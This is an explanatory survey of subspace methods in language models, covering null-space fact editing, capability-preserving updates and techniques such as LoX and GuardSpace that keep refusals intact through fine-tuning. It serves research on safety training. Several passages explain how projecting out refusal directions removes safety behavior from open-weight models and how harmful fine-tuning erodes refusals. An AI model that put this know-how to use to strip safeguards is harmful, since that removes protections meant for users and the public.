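# Subspace methods in language models: protecting capabilities, preserving safety and removing refusals

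## What does it mean to isolate a behavior inside a model?

Subspace methods are techniques for studying and changing language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Researchers have observed that some of a model's behaviors vary along a few directions in the long vectors of numbers it computes. A researcher who finds these directions can strengthen, protect or delete them while leaving most of the model unchanged. Developers use these methods to correct a model without harming its other abilities and to keep it refusing dangerous requests through later training, while other people use them to make a model stop refusing.

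### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training adjusts them, and afterward they stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, with one vector per token at each layer.

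Most current models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the link between these parts as a *residual stream*, a running vector to which each layer adds. The stream starts as the token's embedding e, a vector that stands for the token itself. A layer computes something from the stream as it stands and adds the result, so that after L layers the stream is

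h = e + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L

where f₁ is what the first layer added, and so on. Information that one layer adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. That leaves room for layers to pass different information along different *subspaces*. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin.

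Single entries of this vector have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Individual neurons inside a layer tend to respond to several kinds of feature, so they are also hard to interpret, though they look like better candidates for study than the vector's entries. Attention heads have the same problem, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may involve many neurons at once.

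### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept might be a direction goes back at least to 2013, when researchers noticed regularities in the vectors that language models assigned to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same fixed step separated male from female in both pairs. The general claim is now called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares processing an input to setting many sliders, each of which moves the activation along one direction.

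*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, because several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes a plane rather than a single direction. This is one reason to work with subspaces as well as single directions. The weak version has plenty of support from features such as sentiment, geographic location and political leaning, but it is so loose that hardly any result could count against it.

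The evidence also depends heavily on how the researcher frames the concept. One team took a small existing model trained on records of Othello games, and trained linear classifiers to recover the state of the board from the model's activations. The classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling white pieces from black ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. "The brevity direction", for example, is shorthand for a direction in one model, at one place, on one set of prompts.

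The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. Take one set of inputs that brings out a behavior and a second set that does not. Record the activation at the same place for every input, average each set, and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it)

Dividing v by its length gives a vector d of length one that keeps only the direction. The subtraction roughly cancels whatever the two sets share, such as language or typical subject matter. Any systematic differences between them remain, including unintended ones, so the choice of inputs matters a great deal.

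*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used this method to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model. A second model scored each response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the response meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They then averaged the differences between the paired activations at each of the model's 28 layers, which gave one vector per layer. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found a direction for brevity in a similar way, by contrasting prompts that draw long answers with prompts that ask for a very short summary. Strengthening this direction in five models cut the average answer to a set of test prompts from 107.8 tokens to 60.7.

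That is good evidence that the direction influences length, but weaker evidence that the researchers had found the one place in the model that controls brevity. In one of the five models, SOLAR-10.7B, ordinary further training brought answers back from 72.1 tokens to 128.2, slightly longer than before the edit. Yet across all the models and both behaviors in the study, further training undid at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights, so the old behavior had returned through other changes to the model.

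In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that, in the two cases they examined, the vectors that successfully pushed a model toward an answer were 77 and 26 times as long as the median change in activation when the model does the task naturally. At natural size, these vectors had very little effect. An edit can thus produce the right output without recreating the computation that normally leads to it. In most of this literature, "isolating a behavior" means finding an edit that changes it.

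### Projection

Once a researcher has a direction, *projection* splits any vector into the part that lies along it and the part that does not. For a subspace with several directions, first choose directions that have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix U. The projection onto the subspace is then

P = UUᵀ

where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying a vector x by Uᵀ measures how far x extends along each chosen direction, and multiplying by U rebuilds a vector from those measurements alone. The *complement*, I − P, where I is the identity matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, keeps everything else. Since x = Px + (I − P)x, the two parts always add up to the original.

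For the vector x = (2, 1) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), the extent of x along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. So Px = 2u = (1.2, 1.6), and (I − P)x = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). If u carried brevity, P would keep only the brevity component and I − P would keep everything else. Applying I − P again changes nothing, because no component along u remains.

The arithmetic is exact, but a direction matches a behavior only approximately. If a second behavior also varies partly along u, deleting u damages that behavior too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can change from layer to layer and that different features are rarely exactly perpendicular. Even a nearly right angle is weak evidence that two features are separate, because two random vectors are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues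 note that critics raised this point against early claims that unrelated concepts have specially separated directions.

### Ranking directions by size

Projection needs a matrix U, and where a behavior or an ability involves many directions somebody has to choose which to include. The usual tool is *singular value decomposition*, which rewrites any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

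Each piece takes the part of an input along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along u. The σ's are called the *singular values* and are ordered from largest to smallest. A matrix that triples the first coordinate of a vector and multiplies the second by 0.1 has singular values 3 and 0.1, and dropping the second piece barely changes the matrix. In general, the k pieces with the largest singular values add up to the best approximation to M possible with k pieces, measured by squared error.

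If M is a collection of activation vectors, one per column, the decomposition ranks directions by how much of the vectors' overall size they account for, and the top few u's can serve as the columns of U. If M is the change that training made to a weight matrix, the decomposition ranks directions by how much training changed the matrix along them. Size is only a proxy for importance, because a direction with a small singular value may still carry a behavior that somebody cares about.

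The directions v at the bottom of the ranking, with a singular value of zero, make up the *null space* of M, so M maps every combination of them to zero. Suppose a layer multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W, and a developer changes W to W + ΔW. The output becomes Wz + ΔWz. If ΔWz is zero for every z that a chosen set of inputs produces, the layer's output on those inputs does not change, however large ΔW is. The developer can ensure this by building P from the directions those z's span and replacing ΔW with ΔW(I − P). Real activations tend to spread at least slightly along most directions, so developers treat small singular values as zero, which makes the protection approximate.

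A *low-rank update* changes a weight matrix along only a few directions. It has the form ΔW = BA, where A has r rows, B has r columns, and r is small. Specifying a full update to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes about 16.8 million numbers, while an update with r = 8 takes 65,536. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used way of training a model further with limited computing resources, learns updates of this form.

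### Editing activations and editing weights

*Activation-space* methods change the vectors a model computes as it runs, usually by adding a direction or projecting one out, and their effect ends when the extra code stops running. *Weight-space* methods change the stored parameters, so every copy of the edited model includes the change.

Some activation edits can be written into the weights exactly. Suppose a layer adds Wz to the residual stream, and an edit multiplies that contribution by a fixed matrix A. Since A(Wz) = (AW)z, storing AW in place of W has the same effect with no extra computation at run time. Projection and amplification are both edits of this kind, and Glass and colleagues used amplification to build brevity into their models' weights. Amplification cannot create a behavior from nothing, because it only scales a component that is already present.

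Adding a constant vector is different because it doesn't depend on z. Glass and colleagues write that the weights cannot absorb it. That is true of a weight matrix alone, but many networks also have *biases*, fixed vectors that a layer adds to its output, and a bias can absorb the constant vector. Elhage and colleagues observe that weights can also reproduce a bias if one dimension is reserved to always equal one.

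A shift in activations can only approximately match a weight change learned in training. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared a small change to an MLP's weights with a small shift in the activations entering it. To first order (ignoring terms that involve the square of the change), the effects have the same form except for one term, which comes from changing the MLP's last matrix. A shift after the MLP can supply that term. Using trained shifts at the end of each layer, they came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of retraining every weight, on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. The match fails for larger changes. It is also limited because a shift at the end of the layer acts on the MLP's output combined with the part of the stream that bypasses the MLP, and retraining the MLP leaves that second part alone.

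### Safety training and open weights

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers address this by training models in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *Pre-training* on a very large body of text produces a base model with broad knowledge. *Post-training* then shapes the model's behavior through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer. *Safety training* is the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful behavior. Its most visible result is the *refusal*, in which the model declines a harmful request. What the model learns in post-training, including when to refuse, is stored in the same weights as its knowledge and skills.

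When a company runs a model on its own servers, refusals are one safeguard among several. The company can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off external filters and fine-tune or edit the model as they please. The company also cannot recall the model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when they wrote, and OpenAI cannot reliably stop people from using or sharing the existing copies. The protection that comes with a downloaded copy is the safety behavior in its weights, which is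 exposed to every method described above.

How well refusals fit the geometric picture is an empirical question. Some researchers report that a single direction largely governs them, while others doubt that safety has its own subspace. But the algebra already poses a difficulty for anyone who develops these methods, because separating a behavior from the rest of the model doesn't determine whether a user will keep it or remove it. Lall's Stanford lecture notes *Projectors* define a projector as a matrix that has the same effect applied twice as applied once, and show that if P is a projector, so is I − P. Finding the directions that carry refusals therefore gives both matrices. A developer can use them to keep later training away from those directions, but if the model's weights are open, anyone else can use them to delete what lies along those directions.

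## How do subspace methods protect a model's capabilities?

Changing one behavior of a model tends to disturb others, because the same weights are used in many computations. In *CrispEdit* (2026), Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,000 new facts, such as a singer's voice type and a bird's conservation status. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the model's score on grade-school math problems from 73.5% to 50.0%. *Capability-preserving editing* aims to change one behavior while keeping the model's general abilities fixed. Subspace methods identify which weight changes would disturb those abilities and remove them from each update.

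### Editing as constrained optimization

A *loss* is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. A developer who edits a model has two to consider. The edit loss, L_edit, covers examples of the new behavior. The capability loss, L_cap, covers a *reference set*, a collection of texts or questions that stands in for everything the model should still be able to do. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the edited ones, the task is to

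minimize L_edit(θ) while keeping |L_cap(θ) − L_cap(θ₀)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance.

A developer could instead train on a weighted sum of the two losses. Ikram and colleagues point out that the developer then has to find the right weighting, and that training takes a lot of compute because the reference set is usually far larger than the set of edits. With projection, the developer analyzes the reference set once and can reuse the result for many edits.

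### Null-space editing

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) used projection to correct facts. The method treats the last matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The input vector is a *key*, which encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games" and "took place in". The output vector is a *value*, which encodes the answer, "Paris". To change the answer, a developer adds a matrix Δ to W so that the key leads to a new value. But Δ also acts on every other key. Earlier methods such as MEMIT only penalized these side effects, and the damage built up over thousands of edits.

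AlphaEdit limits the damage in four steps:

1. Run 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and collect their keys as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Decompose K₀K₀ᵀ, which is much smaller than K₀ but gives the same ranking of directions.
3. Keep only the directions whose singular values are close to zero (at most 0.01), and form the projector P onto them.
4. Find the update of the form ΔP that best sends the new keys to their new values.

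Every update of this form lies in the approximate null space of the reference keys, so (W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀ and the reference facts keep almost the same values. For step 4, let K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and let K_p hold the keys of facts the developer has already edited. The update is the ΔP that minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The first term makes the new edits take effect, the second protects the earlier ones, and the third keeps the update small. A single formula gives the solution.

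After Llama 3 8B received 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. Scores on six general language tests stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits, but fell toward zero with the competing methods. Protection was weaker on prompts about related subjects, where the answer should have stayed the same but the model's score fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. An edit that changes the output for one key also changes it for similar keys, unless the reference set covers them.

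Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main editing results and extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance held to about 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, fell from roughly 0.6 to near 0.1. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the null space becomes saturated as edits accumulate. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the assumption that the effect of a change to W reaches the residual stream unaltered. The edited models also wrote incoherent text even where their probability-based scores were excellent, though Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out a fault in the published code.

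### Low-curvature projection

AlphaEdit preserves a layer's outputs on the reference set whether or not those outputs make any difference to what the model finally writes. CrispEdit works with the capability loss itself. Write Δθ for the change in the weights, θ − θ₀. Close to the original weights,

L_cap(θ) ≈ L_cap(θ₀) + gᵀΔθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

where g is the *gradient*, the slope of the loss in each direction, and H is the *Hessian*, a matrix that records how sharply the loss curves. If training has brought the model to a minimum of the capability loss, g is zero, and the constraint becomes quadratic:

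ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ ε

Here ε includes the factor of ½. In large networks, most of the curvature lies along relatively few directions, so an edit can move the weights a long way in the other directions while hardly changing the capability loss.

To stay on the floor, CrispEdit decomposes the Hessian as H = UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are directions, and Σ lists their curvatures σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … from largest to smallest. The developer picks a threshold γ, such as 0.9, and finds the smallest number k of directions that together account for that share of the total curvature. The projector discards those k directions and keeps the rest:

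P_γ = U_{>k}U_{>k}ᵀ

With curvatures of 90, 9 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the method would discard only the first direction. The developer then trains the model as usual, but multiplies the gradient of the edit loss by P_γ before every step.

Applying this recipe to a real language model raises two problems. The first is that developers rarely train a model all the way to a minimum, so g is not zero. Ikram and colleagues therefore measure the change in capability with a *Bregman divergence*, which subtracts the part of the change in loss that is linear in the model's outputs. This divergence has no slope at θ₀, and its curvature there is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, G, which is closely related to the ordinary Hessian. G is the average of JᵀH_yJ over the reference examples, where J describes how the model's outputs change with its weights and H_y describes how the loss curves as the outputs change.

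The second obstacle is the size of G, which has about 280 trillion entries for a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. A standard approximation, K-FAC, builds each layer's part of G from two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. Together they have about 34 million entries, and CrispEdit can apply the projection without constructing the full projector.

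Ikram and colleagues also prove that AlphaEdit's constraint is stricter than CrispEdit's. Suppose an update ΔW to one layer satisfies AlphaEdit's condition exactly, so that ΔWa = 0 for every vector a that enters the layer on the reference set. The update then leaves the layer's output, and everything the model computes from it, unchanged on every reference example. This means that JΔw = 0, where Δw is ΔW written as one long vector. Since G is an average of terms JᵀH_yJ, GΔw = 0 too, so every update that AlphaEdit permits lies in the null space of G. CrispEdit also permits some updates that AlphaEdit rules out, because a layer's output can change without affecting the model's output.

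The proof covers exact null spaces, but both methods use approximate ones, so it doesn't show which works better in practice. A small experiment suggested that the extra room is useful. The team trained a classifier of handwritten digit images to recognize clothing, comparing several projectors. For the same gain on clothing, projectors built from curvature preserved more digit accuracy than one built from activations, and the K-FAC approximation did nearly as well as the exact Hessian.

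### Three thousand edits to a Llama model

In their main test, Ikram and colleagues edited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with 3,000 facts from each of three datasets. *Reliability* is the share of edits for which a second model judged the edited model's freely written answer correct. They measured it with and without a short instruction to answer the question. They then tested general abilities with benchmarks including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. All figures are percentages.

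| Dataset | Method | Reliability with instruction | Reliability without | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | – | – | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| ZsRE | Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
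| CounterFact | Plain fine-tuning | 12.3 | 1.6 | 67.4 | 18.0 |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| WikiBigEdit | Plain fine-tuning | 23.3 | 4.2 | 69.5 | 59.0 |

CrispEdit preserved both abilities on all three datasets. Each GSM8K score comes from only 200 problems, so the small gains are probably due to chance. CrispEdit made the ZsRE edits in about four minutes, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours. However, CrispEdit's edits depended more on the wording of the prompt. Without the instruction, AlphaEdit was more reliable on CounterFact and far more reliable on WikiBigEdit.

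Plain fine-tuning, which trains directly on the new facts with no constraint, reproduced them very poorly because it destroyed some of the ability the model needs to write an answer. Earlier studies usually tested an edited model by giving it the correct answer's earlier tokens and checking whether it predicted the next one. By that measure, plain fine-tuning scored 99.1% on ZsRE. When the same model had to write an answer by itself, it could produce "endangered species" and then repeat the phrase over and over.

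The choice of ability test matters just as much. Plain fine-tuning on ZsRE barely changed the MMLU score but lowered the GSM8K score by more than 23 points, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. Differences between tests may also help explain why Fang and colleagues found no loss of ability after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits while Ikram and colleagues found a large one. Ikram and colleagues' own explanation is that AlphaEdit leaves too little room for edits unless the developer sets a loose threshold, which lets through updates that do harm.

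CrispEdit has a similar trade-off. On CounterFact, lowering γ to 0.5 cut the GSM8K score to 43.5%, while raising it to 0.99 kept GSM8K at 76.5% but reduced reliability from 79.4% to 51.6%. CrispEdit's results were also weaker on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After the ZsRE edits, the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 48.3% to 32.8%, though its GSM8K score did not fall. AlphaEdit did much worse on this model, with GSM8K at 2.0%.

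The reference set can be small. Ikram and colleagues repeated the ZsRE edits with reference sets of between 10 and 100,000 Wikipedia samples. With 10 samples, the GSM8K score was 57.5%, not much better than with no projection. It rose to 74.0% with 50 samples and 75.0% with 100, where MMLU was 69.4% and reliability was 74.2%. Larger sets did not clearly improve ability further. The Wikipedia samples protected arithmetic, presumably because encyclopedia text and arithmetic rely on some of the same sensitive directions.

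### Adding safety at less cost to ability

Safety training also edits a model and can also reduce its abilities, a loss researchers call the *alignment tax*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in two models in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They fine-tuned each model on examples of refusals, then applied *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to disguised harmful requests, rose from 44.8 to 95.5 out of 100. But its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 64.3% to 51.9%. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 67.3% to 43.3%.

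How much capability a model loses in safety training depends on the method. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. W-DOOR cut the model's *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests it answers, from 13.8% to 0.5% on the HarmBench test, but also lowered its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 74.8% to 37.2%. BFPO left the MATH score at 74.6% but only reduced the attack success rate to 11.3%.

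Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to interference between gradients. A step that makes the model safer may also have a component that makes it worse at something else. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), removes that component. It computes one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful ones. From these it builds perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length one, and it corrects each safety gradient g to

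g̃ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

A small step along g̃ leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order, and Sun and colleagues prove that no other direction with this property reduces the safety loss faster. OGPSA uses only the slope of the capability loss, while CrispEdit uses its curvature. The slope changes as the weights move, so OGPSA recomputes the reference gradients every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in fine-tuning. In a DPO test without this recomputation, OGPSA gave no protection on short factual questions.

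With OGPSA, Qwen kept an IFEval score of 64.0% after the full sequence of safety training and scored 97.1 on StrongReject. Llama scored 57.7% on IFEval, which recovers more than half of the loss, but it also lost some of the safety gain. It refused 45.8% of toxic chat requests, compared with 59.4% after ordinary safety training and 15.8% before any safety training.

Sun and colleagues report that the method raises "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. These figures average the relative changes on ten tests, so they depend heavily on SimpleQA, a hard factual test on which every version of both models scored below 5%. A 2.5-point difference on SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which Qwen's average rose, and Llama's average would not have risen at all without SimpleQA. The IFEval results are better evidence that the method works.

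Niu and colleagues' method, null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), applies AlphaEdit's projector to reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a separate safety classifier scores them, and training makes the safer answers more likely. Before each update, NSPO projects the gradient for every weight matrix into the approximate null space of that matrix's inputs on 1,000 general samples of common sense, math and code. The projection replaces the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. In a comparison without the projection, training with the penalty preserved ability but lost much of the safety gain. Removing the penalty kept more of that gain but reduced ability.

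NSPO cut Qwen's attack success rate on HarmBench from 13.8% to 0.5%, matching W-DOOR's result, while the model's scores stayed at 75.1% on MATH and 71.7% on MMLU. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2%. That model's largest loss of ability was on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, where its win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. When Niu and colleagues enlarged the reference set from 500 samples to 2,000, ability improved and safety declined, because a larger set leaves a smaller null space for the safety updates.

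Neither team tested *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. This gap matters because a model can lower its attack success rate simply by refusing more often. Sun and colleagues used the XSTest benchmark, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, but ran only its unsafe half.

Over-refusal is the main concern of Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*. The simplest way to make a model refuse more is to add a refusal direction r to its activations, but this affects harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. AlphaSteer makes the addition depend on the activation h:

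h′ = h + λΔPh

Here λ sets the strength, and P projects onto the approximate null space of activations from harmless prompts. For those prompts Ph is close to zero, so almost nothing changes. The method fits Δ by least squares so that ΔPh is close to r for a set of harmful prompts.

The algebra also shows where AlphaSteer could fail. If a harmful prompt produces an activation that lies entirely among the harmless directions, Ph is zero and the method adds nothing. A harmless prompt unlike any in the reference set may have a large Ph, and the model may then refuse it. Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer induced refusals more effectively than earlier steering methods across many kinds of attack, with little loss of general ability. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that its competing method balanced safety and ability better than AlphaSteer on three models, and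 that AlphaSteer's losses were largest on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### The limits of the reference set

All of these methods protect what the reference set captures, which can be more or less than the developer intended. In CrispEdit, Wikipedia text was enough to protect arithmetic. In a DPO test of OGPSA, a reference set of helpful answers gave little protection to truthfulness. Safety training alone lowered Qwen's SimpleQA score from 3.3% to 1.6%. The score after training was 1.9% when OGPSA protected the helpfulness gradient and 3.2% when it protected the truthfulness gradient.

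A reference set can leave out refusals. AlphaEdit's, for example, consists of facts from Wikipedia. When Suresh and Hariharan ran XSTest on models they had edited with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B's ability to tell which requests to refuse held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. This is only weak evidence that AlphaEdit protects safety less than other abilities, because the model's reading comprehension collapsed at about the same point. Whether CrispEdit preserves refusals is an open question, because none of the five ability tests that Ikram and colleagues ran measures them. A developer who wants to preserve refusals can include them in the reference set, and methods that protect safety during fine-tuning use a similar idea.

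The projector also depends only on the model and the reference set, not on the content of the edit, so the calculation is the same whether an edit is true or false. Fang and colleagues present this independence as a convenience, since a developer can compute P once and use it for any later edit. The edits in CounterFact are falsehoods, such as the wrong capital for France, and CrispEdit installed them about as reliably as the facts in the other two datasets, while protecting MMLU and GSM8K scores just as well.

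Ikram and colleagues name "editing out harmful generation" as a future use of CrispEdit, and Fang and colleagues suggest that null-space projection could improve safety without degrading other abilities. The same constraint would protect those abilities just as well during an edit that made a model less safe.

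## How do they preserve safety during fine-tuning?

The methods in the previous section change a model's behavior while preserving its abilities. Fine-tuning raises the reverse problem of adding an ability while preserving safety behavior. For example, a developer who trains a chat model on math problems wants it to keep refusing dangerous requests, but refusals often weaken during such training, even when every example is harmless. Researchers call further training that weakens a model's safety behavior *harmful fine-tuning*, whether or not the harm is intended.

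In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety a model accidentally loses during fine-tuning. They aligned Llama-2-7B with DPO until it answered none of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary data. The attack success rate rose to 11% after training on the math problems in GSM8K, 32% after training on Alpaca and 52% after training on Dolly. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers, from which the team had removed safety-related examples.

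The loss of safety varies between models. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on math problems, then tested them with a mix of plain and disguised harmful requests. The attack success rate ranged from 3.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

To protect refusals, a developer first has to decide which part of the model produces them. Some methods compare the aligned model with its base model. Others record how the aligned model's weights respond to harmful prompts.

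### Comparing the aligned model with its base

For each weight matrix, the difference

ΔW_align = W_aligned − W_base

contains everything that alignment training changed, which may include more than refusals. Hsu and colleagues used this difference in Safe LoRA (2024), an early method. The user fine-tunes with LoRA as usual, and Safe LoRA then projects the finished update onto directions taken from ΔW_align. AsFT, a 2025 method, acts during training and penalizes the part of each update that is perpendicular to ΔW_align. Both treat movement along the alignment difference as safe and other movement as suspect.

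Constraining fine-tuning to preserve safety can sharply limit what the model learns. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, AsFT kept attack success to 5.3%, but the model solved only 19.7% of the test problems, compared with 41.2% after unconstrained training.

Low-rank extrapolation (LoX), the method of Perin and colleagues, leaves the later training alone. The developer strengthens the alignment difference once, before anyone fine-tunes the model:

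1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get ΔW_align for each matrix.
2. Decompose ΔW_align into pieces ranked by singular value.
3. Find the smallest number k for which the base weights plus the top k pieces alone refuse almost as reliably as the aligned model.
4. Add an extra copy of those k pieces, scaled by a factor α.

With the top k output directions as the columns of U_k, the result is

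W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + αU_kU_kᵀΔW_align

The main experiment used k = 6 and α = 1.25, which multiplied the top six pieces by 2.25 and left the rest of the difference unchanged. For the other three models, three pieces were enough to restore refusals.

LoX is based on the idea that fine-tuning shrinks the top pieces, so a model with larger ones can lose more before it starts answering harmful requests. To support this, Perin and colleagues measured how much of the total change from the base model lay along the top ten directions. In the model above, that proportion fell from 0.387 to 0.218 after training on GSM8K. It fell further, from 0.431 to 0.170, in a version aligned with about a third as many examples, which also lost more of its safety. This evidence is suggestive, but any training adds to the total change, so the proportion would fall even if fine-tuning left the top directions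 untouched.

LoX lowered the attack success rate from 11% to 0% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, from 32% to 9% on Alpaca, and from 52% to 7% on Dolly. The model still learned its tasks. Its GSM8K accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 37.1% without LoX, and its helpfulness after fine-tuning on Dolly, as rated by a second model, was 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.07 without LoX.

Mixing safety examples into the training data, at 2.5% of the total, is a much simpler defense and did at least as well as LoX on all three datasets, with attack success rates of 0%, 4% and 0%. However, the person doing the fine-tuning has to agree to add the examples. LoX also did better when the training examples were themselves harmful, with an attack success rate of 9%, compared with 57% for mixing in safety examples and 63% for no defense.

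The results above are LoX's best. On Mistral-7B, it reduced attack success after Alpaca training only from 69% to 66%. When Perin and colleagues trained harder on Dolly to make the model as helpful as possible, attack success was 33% with LoX and 60% without it. They also tried a training set designed to make the model obey every request, and attack success in three runs with LoX was 12%, 38% and 77%. On the Llama model with less alignment training, LoX raised average attack success in this test from 69.3% to 81.3%.

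Strengthening the difference can make answers worse even before fine-tuning. The main model's helpfulness fell from 2.08 to 1.79, and at α = 1.5 its answers became garbled. Amplifying all of ΔW_align, instead of just the top pieces, garbled the output sooner.

### Recording the response to harmful prompts

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which doesn't need the base model. GuardSpace uses the same kind of null-space projector as AlphaEdit, but its reference set consists of harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. It also chooses the starting point of the LoRA update, or *adapter*, to help preserve those refusals.

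1. Run several hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model. For each weight matrix W, collect the input vectors as the columns of X and compute C = XXᵀ.
2. Decompose WC, then multiply by the inverse of C to recover W as a sum of pieces. The pieces with the largest singular values contribute most to the layer's response to harmful prompts.
3. Freeze those pieces, and use the 128 with the smallest singular values as the starting adapter B₀A₀.
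4. Build the projector P onto the null space of C, and place it in front of the adapter.

During fine-tuning, only B and A change, and the layer computes

y = (W − B₀A₀P)x + BAPx

Before training, BA equals B₀A₀, so the adapter terms cancel and the layer behaves as it did originally. For any input x that the harmful prompts produce, Px is zero, so the output stays at Wx no matter how much training changes B and A.

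As with AlphaEdit, the protection is presumably only approximate in practice, and it extends to new harmful prompts only if they use the same directions as the prompts in the set. With 120 prompts in the set, 24.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unseen malicious prompts were unsafe. This rate levelled off at 4–6% once the set had more than about 220 prompts.

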